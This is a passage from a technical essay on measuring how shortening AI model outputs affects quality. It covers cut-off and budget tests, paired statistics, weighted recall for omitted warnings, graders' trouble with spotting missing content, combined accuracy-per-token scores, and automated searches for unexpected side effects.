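A developer can vary length with a prompt, an effort setting or a token budget, or by cutting off the reasoning at different points. Cutting it off shows how much of the existing reasoning the answer depended on, but not how well the model would do if it knew the limit in advance. Planning for the limit can make a large difference, since MinimalLM's planned answers were complete far more often than truncated answers of the same length.

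Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, used the cut-off method on six models. For each question, they sampled 16 chains of thought and cut each one about every 256 tokens. They then had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after the point where accuracy first reached its highest measured value. Accuracy at the end of the full chain was nine percentage points below that value.

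These results suggest a lot of wasted reasoning, but the method probably exaggerates the nine-point loss because it picks the highest of many noisy measurements. An average chain of 8,281 tokens has about 32 steps. If accuracy were 50% throughout the chain, the highest of 33 measurements would average about 75%, and the full chain would appear to lose 25 points. This error is much smaller when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, which may partly explain why the measured loss was 1.8 points on MATH500 and 17 on the GPQA science questions.

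The tasks also have to be hard enough that shortening can reduce quality. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort, and o3 scored 97% at every effort level. These results show that the extra tokens were unnecessary for basic arithmetic, but they don't show whether harder tasks need them.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) proposes a "minimum sufficient budget", the smallest budget at which, and above which, a model keeps at least 95% of the accuracy it has with no token limit. For the model tested, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, on GSM8K and MATH500, but no budget was sufficient on AIME. The definition is lenient, because a budget can qualify even if it lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 85.5%.

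Some budget tests partly measure how much a model usually writes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored six models at budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that their accuracy fell at very different rates. The models averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens without a limit, and those with shorter reasoning tended to lose less. But the study simulated some of the budgets, and if it did so by counting every answer over the limit as a failure, a model that usually writes 18,000 tokens would do badly at 8,000 even if it could have solved the problems within that limit.

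Counting only part of the output can also mislead. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures wasted effort on easy questions by counting only the text that a model marks as thinking. Models without a separate chain of thought therefore use zero tokens by this count, however much they write. A model could also appear more efficient by moving its reasoning into the answer.

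Du and colleagues avoid this by counting all tokens, which is the right measure of cost. But a developer can't tell from the total whether a model saved 300 tokens by skipping a check in its reasoning or by dropping warnings from its answer. Counting reasoning and answer tokens separately shows which part got shorter, so the developer knows whether to look for missing reasoning steps or missing content in the answer.

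### Fixing difficulty and required content in advance

Difficulty groups should come from a separate set of attempts by the old model. Otherwise, the new model will seem to improve on questions where the old one was just unlucky. For example, an old model that solves a question half the time has a 25% chance of solving it only once in four attempts. This problem may have affected Pardinas and colleagues' AIME groups. Sorting by the new model's results would create the opposite error.

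The list of required content has to be written before its writer sees any of the answers. Someone who has read a long answer may include whatever it happened to mention, and someone who has read only the short answer may not think of what it left out. For medical or legal questions, people who know the subject should write the list and mark the items whose absence could cause harm.

### Paired differences

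Both models answer the same tasks, so the developer can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. This is much more precise than comparing two separate averages.

Suppose the old model solves 370 of 500 tasks. The new model fails 40 of those but solves 20 that the old model failed, so the score falls from 74% to 70%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from a 9.6-point loss to a 1.6-point gain, which is consistent with no change. Using the 60 tasks whose results changed gives an interval from a 7.0-point loss to a 1.0-point loss.

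An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that shortening was harmless. A developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, such as two points, and then check whether the interval rules out a larger loss. If it runs from a three-point loss to a two-point gain, the developer needs to test on more tasks. The tasks also have to cover more than one kind of work, since Anthropic's first tests of the word limits in Claude Code missed a regression that a broader set of tests found.

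### Checking the grader

Before trusting a grader, the developer can give it answers whose relative quality is already known:

- To see whether it notices missing content, cut the last third from a good answer and clean up the ending so that it looks finished. The score should fall.
- To see whether it rewards length, add greetings and repetition to a short answer. The score should not rise.
- To see whether it notices one important omission, replace a warning with filler of the same length. The score should fall even though the length hasn't changed.

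If a grader fails the last check, it can't show that a length penalty preserves warnings, however many answers it grades.

### The cost of asking again

A short answer saves less if the user has to ask for the rest. Suppose a complete answer takes 200 tokens and a shorter one takes 150, but 30% of users then ask a follow-up question that takes another 200 tokens to answer. The shorter version uses 210 tokens on average, not counting the input tokens that the model has to process again. Those users also have to notice that something is missing, type another question and wait.

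*EA-Bench* (2026), which tests how efficiently AI services work from imperfect instructions, measures this kind of effort. It reports the number of tool calls, requests for facts and interactions with the user beside each service's score, and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. But users won't ask about omissions they don't notice, such as the missing warning about bleach.

### Counting omissions

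Recall and precision should be measured separately. Recall is the share of required facts that an answer includes, and precision is the share of its claims that are true. The weight of each required fact should reflect how much harm leaving it out could do.

For the question about mould in grout, the required items might be using diluted bleach, waiting ten minutes and rinsing, each with a weight of 1. Opening a window could have a weight of 2, and not mixing bleach with vinegar or an ammonia cleaner could have a weight of 5.

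| Answer | Recall | Weighted recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 31 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 words | 60% | 30% | 100% |

The two longer answers have the same scores, so the 31-word version is the better choice. The shortest answer has perfect precision but loses most of its weighted recall.

If the developer measured only recall, a model could score well by listing every conceivable hazard, real or not. Precision penalizes the false ones. Neither measure penalizes true but irrelevant claims, so the developer still has to report length.

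Averages can hide serious omissions here too. If 90 of 100 answers are complete and the other 10 leave out the bleach warning, average weighted recall is still 95%. The developer should also report that 10% of the answers lacked a critical item.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, grades the harm from what an answer leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. Its plans were public before testing began, which makes it harder to adjust the scoring to suit the results. On two of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0.8 and 4.0, a difference that an average would hide. Many of the scores come from a single response, so the benchmark is more useful here as an example of how to weight omissions than as a precise ranking.

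An answer can also include the required information but cover it inadequately. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared answers in Bengali and English using lists of required information, and scored each item that an answer didn't fully provide as omitted, incorrect, insufficient or partial. The number of critical omissions did not differ between the languages. But two of the three models covered the required information less well in Bengali, so counting omissions alone would have missed the problem. The compressed grout advice could fail in the same way.

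### Why graders miss absent content

Models are much worse at detecting what is missing from a text than what is in it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

The score is F1, which combines recall and precision, because a model could get perfect recall by copying the whole original. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

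Fu and colleagues then tested three models with lines inserted into the poems and code instead of removed. All three found nearly every inserted line in the poems. On average, they scored 56.9 points lower when they had to find missing lines. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a concern for length penalties because a short answer might lack only one important sentence.

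The team suspects that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one part of a text to another. A missing line leaves attention with nothing to match. Consistent with this, performance rose by 35.7% on average when the team put a marker at each gap.

A grader usually has a harder task than these models did, because it has no complete original to compare the answer with. But it can use its own knowledge of what a good answer should include, and newer models may be better at the task.

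*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written clinical notes. When LLM judges checked errors that other judges had reported, they confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and only 6.1% of the omissions. Some of the rejected omissions may have been false alarms, but omissions may also be harder to confirm because, unlike wrong doses, they leave no text in the note to quote.

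A checklist can help because it replaces the open question "What is missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does the answer say not to mix bleach with ammonia?", so the judge can look for a particular statement. In the clinical study, an automatic search for better grading prompts led to the same idea, and the best prompt included an instruction to list the required items. A grader can't use a marker like those in AbsenceBench, because whoever placed it would already have to know what was missing.

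A checklist misses whatever its writers forgot, and judges can still disagree about whether an answer satisfies an item. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) recommend using several judges and reporting how often they agree. This at least shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge.

### Reducing accuracy and length to one number

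Researchers have proposed many scores that combine accuracy with length. In the formulas below, T is the average number of tokens:

- Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens.
- Aggarwal and colleagues use the area under a curve. For each limit up to 1,000 thinking tokens, they calculate the share of answers that are correct and within the limit, and then average these shares. This works out the same as a flat charge on correct answers of 0.001 points per thinking token, up to the limit.
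- Du and colleagues' OckScore is accuracy in percentage points minus 10 ln(1 + T/10,000).
- Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, compare a model with a baseline. Their Accuracy-Efficiency Score is the fractional cut in length, plus three times any fractional gain in accuracy or minus five times any fractional loss.
- *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) multiplies accuracy by a factor that falls exponentially as length goes from the shortest in a set range to the longest.

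These scores rate the 2,000-token answers differently when applied to the two models from the start of this section's example. The calculations assume that every answer has the average length and use a limit of 4,000 tokens for the area.

| | Old model, 2,000 tokens | Old model, 500 tokens | New model, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| OckScore | 72.2 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
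| Accuracy-Efficiency Score | 0 | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| Area under the curve | 37% | 53% | 58% |
| Accuracy with exponential penalty | 27% | 60% | 66% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.32 |

All the scores rank the new model above the old one at 500 tokens. OckScore ranks the old model's 2,000-token answers first, the Accuracy-Efficiency Score ranks them second, and the last three scores rank them last. The scores use the same data, so the order depends on how much accuracy each formula trades for each token saved. A single setting can also change the order. If the limit for the area were 20,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the 2,000-token answers would come first.

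The exponential penalty can be especially severe. At the setting used in the table, a model that gets everything right at the longest length scores 0.37, while a model that is right 40% of the time at the shortest length scores 0.40.

Measuring quality as correct answers per token can favor a model that gives up on hard questions. Suppose a model solves nine questions in 200 tokens each and a tenth in 4,000. It has ten correct answers in 5,800 tokens, or 1.7 per 1,000 tokens. If it instead gives a ten-token wrong answer to the tenth question, it has nine correct answers in 1,810 tokens, or 5.0 per 1,000, which is nearly three times as high.

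*From Long to Short* (2025) tries to prevent this by counting each wrong answer as if it were as long as the longest wrong answer. Counting 4,000 tokens for the tenth question lowers the ratio to 1.6, so giving up no longer helps. But if every wrong answer is short, the counted length is short too, and the method no longer prevents the problem.

Averaging a separate ratio of correct answers to tokens for each question is worse still. A model that answers one question correctly in ten tokens and gets nine others wrong averages 10 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, while a model that answers all ten correctly in 200 tokens each averages only 5. Kaiser and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing total correct answers by total tokens, which gives the first model 0.55 if its wrong answers are also 200 tokens long.

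They also split the ratio into parts that help to explain it:

$$\text{correct answers per 1,000 tokens}=1000\times\frac{\text{share completed}\times\text{accuracy when completed}}{\text{average tokens}}$$

On a logic benchmark, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 76% and 75%, but o4-mini's ratio was about 2.3 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the token limit first. A developer could respond by raising the limit or shortening the reasoning, whereas a model that finished with wrong answers would need better reasoning. In the example of the old and new models, accuracy fell, so the parts would show that the ratio rose from 0.37 to 1.32 entirely because of length.

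A combined score can also hide a mistake, as a table in the January 2025 version of *O1-Pruner* shows. A prompt that asked a model to solve problems quickly cut its GSM8K accuracy from 89.2% to 81.7% and the length of its answers from 530 tokens to 447. The table lists a score of +0.41 for this prompt, almost as high as the +0.43 for Luo and colleagues' own method, which raised accuracy to 91.4%. Their formula gives −0.26 for the prompt. The published figure matches the result of adding three times the accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times that loss. The error makes the prompt look successful to a reader who checks only the combined score.

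Some scores are designed to limit how much brevity can make up for errors. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) treats accuracy and efficiency as complements, so a gain in efficiency can't fully offset a loss of accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy reasoning adds per token generated. Reasoning therefore gets no credit for questions that the model could already answer without it, but the measure still favours gains that take the fewest tokens.

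Aggarwal and colleagues score easy and hard questions separately, using the area for the easy set and ordinary accuracy for the hard set. Separate scores are more informative than one average, but Aggarwal and colleagues then combine them into an F1 score. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B scored 95.8% on the easy set and 14.0% on the hard set, for a combined 24.5%. With thinking, it scored 16.3% and 47.7%, for a combined 24.3%. The combined scores are almost equal, although the thinking version solved more than three times as many hard problems.

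Accuracy at a fixed budget is easier to interpret than any of these. A developer with a limit of 500 tokens per answer needs to know how many tasks each model solves within 500 tokens. Accuracy may differ at other budgets, so the developer should measure several and publish all the results. The area under the curve of accuracy against budget is a reasonable summary if no single budget matters most, but it can hide the point where two models' curves cross.

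Small differences in any score need a confidence interval. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort answered eight more of OckBench's 200 questions correctly than at medium effort, but it used nearly three times as many tokens and had a lower OckScore, 81.6 compared with 82.2. With 200 questions, the standard error of the accuracy alone is more than two points, so the OckScore ranking could easily change with a different set of questions.

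### Searching for changes that nobody thought to test

Checklists and benchmarks only test for problems that someone expected. The missing code and skipped spelling checks in the Qwen3-4B study came to light because two researchers spent time looking for side effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate part of this search:

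1. They group similar prompts and collect answers to each prompt from the original and changed models.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in behaviour.
3. Another language model sees new answers one at a time, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the proposed difference.
4. A statistical test keeps only differences that separate the two models reliably, with a correction for the number of proposals tested.
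5. A language model summarises the differences that remain.

To check the method, the team prompted a model to adopt 36 different personas. In every run, the search identified the persona from at least one group of unrelated prompts, and on average it did so from 65% of the groups. It also found real changes in a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning. On one set of prompts, 108 of the 135 proposed differences passed the test.

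Differences in persona are easier to find than a missing caveat because a persona affects most of what a model writes. If a length penalty removes a warning from 3% of answers, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 pairs contains an example. Even if one does, the language model that proposes differences may overlook the omission for the same reasons that graders do.

The most obvious difference after training with a length penalty will be that the new model writes less, which makes it harder to compare the quality of its responses with the old model's. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing responses of the same length. The prompts should include tasks where omissions matter, such as editing whole files, checking documents and giving safety advice.

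The statistical test shows that a difference is real, but not whether it is harmful. A search might find that the new model "gives direct instructions without discussing exceptions", which could mean that it cut padding or that it left out warnings. To find out which, the developer can write a checklist for the exceptions and run the paired comparison on new prompts.
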